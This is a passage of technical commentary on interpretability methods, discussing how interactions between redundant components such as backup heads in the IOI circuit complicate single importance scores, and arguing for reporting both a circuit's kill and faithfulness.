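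The argument for reporting interactions is weaker when many components of a network share a function. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions then mix several relationships and become hard to interpret. They could interpret the values in the IOI circuit because earlier work had already established what its heads do.

The two positions are largely compatible, and Vaidyanathan is the first author of both *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and *Slaying the Hydra*, which describes single scores as distorted by interactions. The positions conflict only if someone presents a corrected score as the component's true importance. Every correction assumes a particular state for the rest of the network, such as backups pinned at their clean values or several attention scores suppressed at once, and a different choice gives a different score. A researcher can use such scores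 to find a circuit and still report both its kill and its faithfulness. Reporting both takes four measurements and shows how strongly the circuit interacts with the rest of the network.
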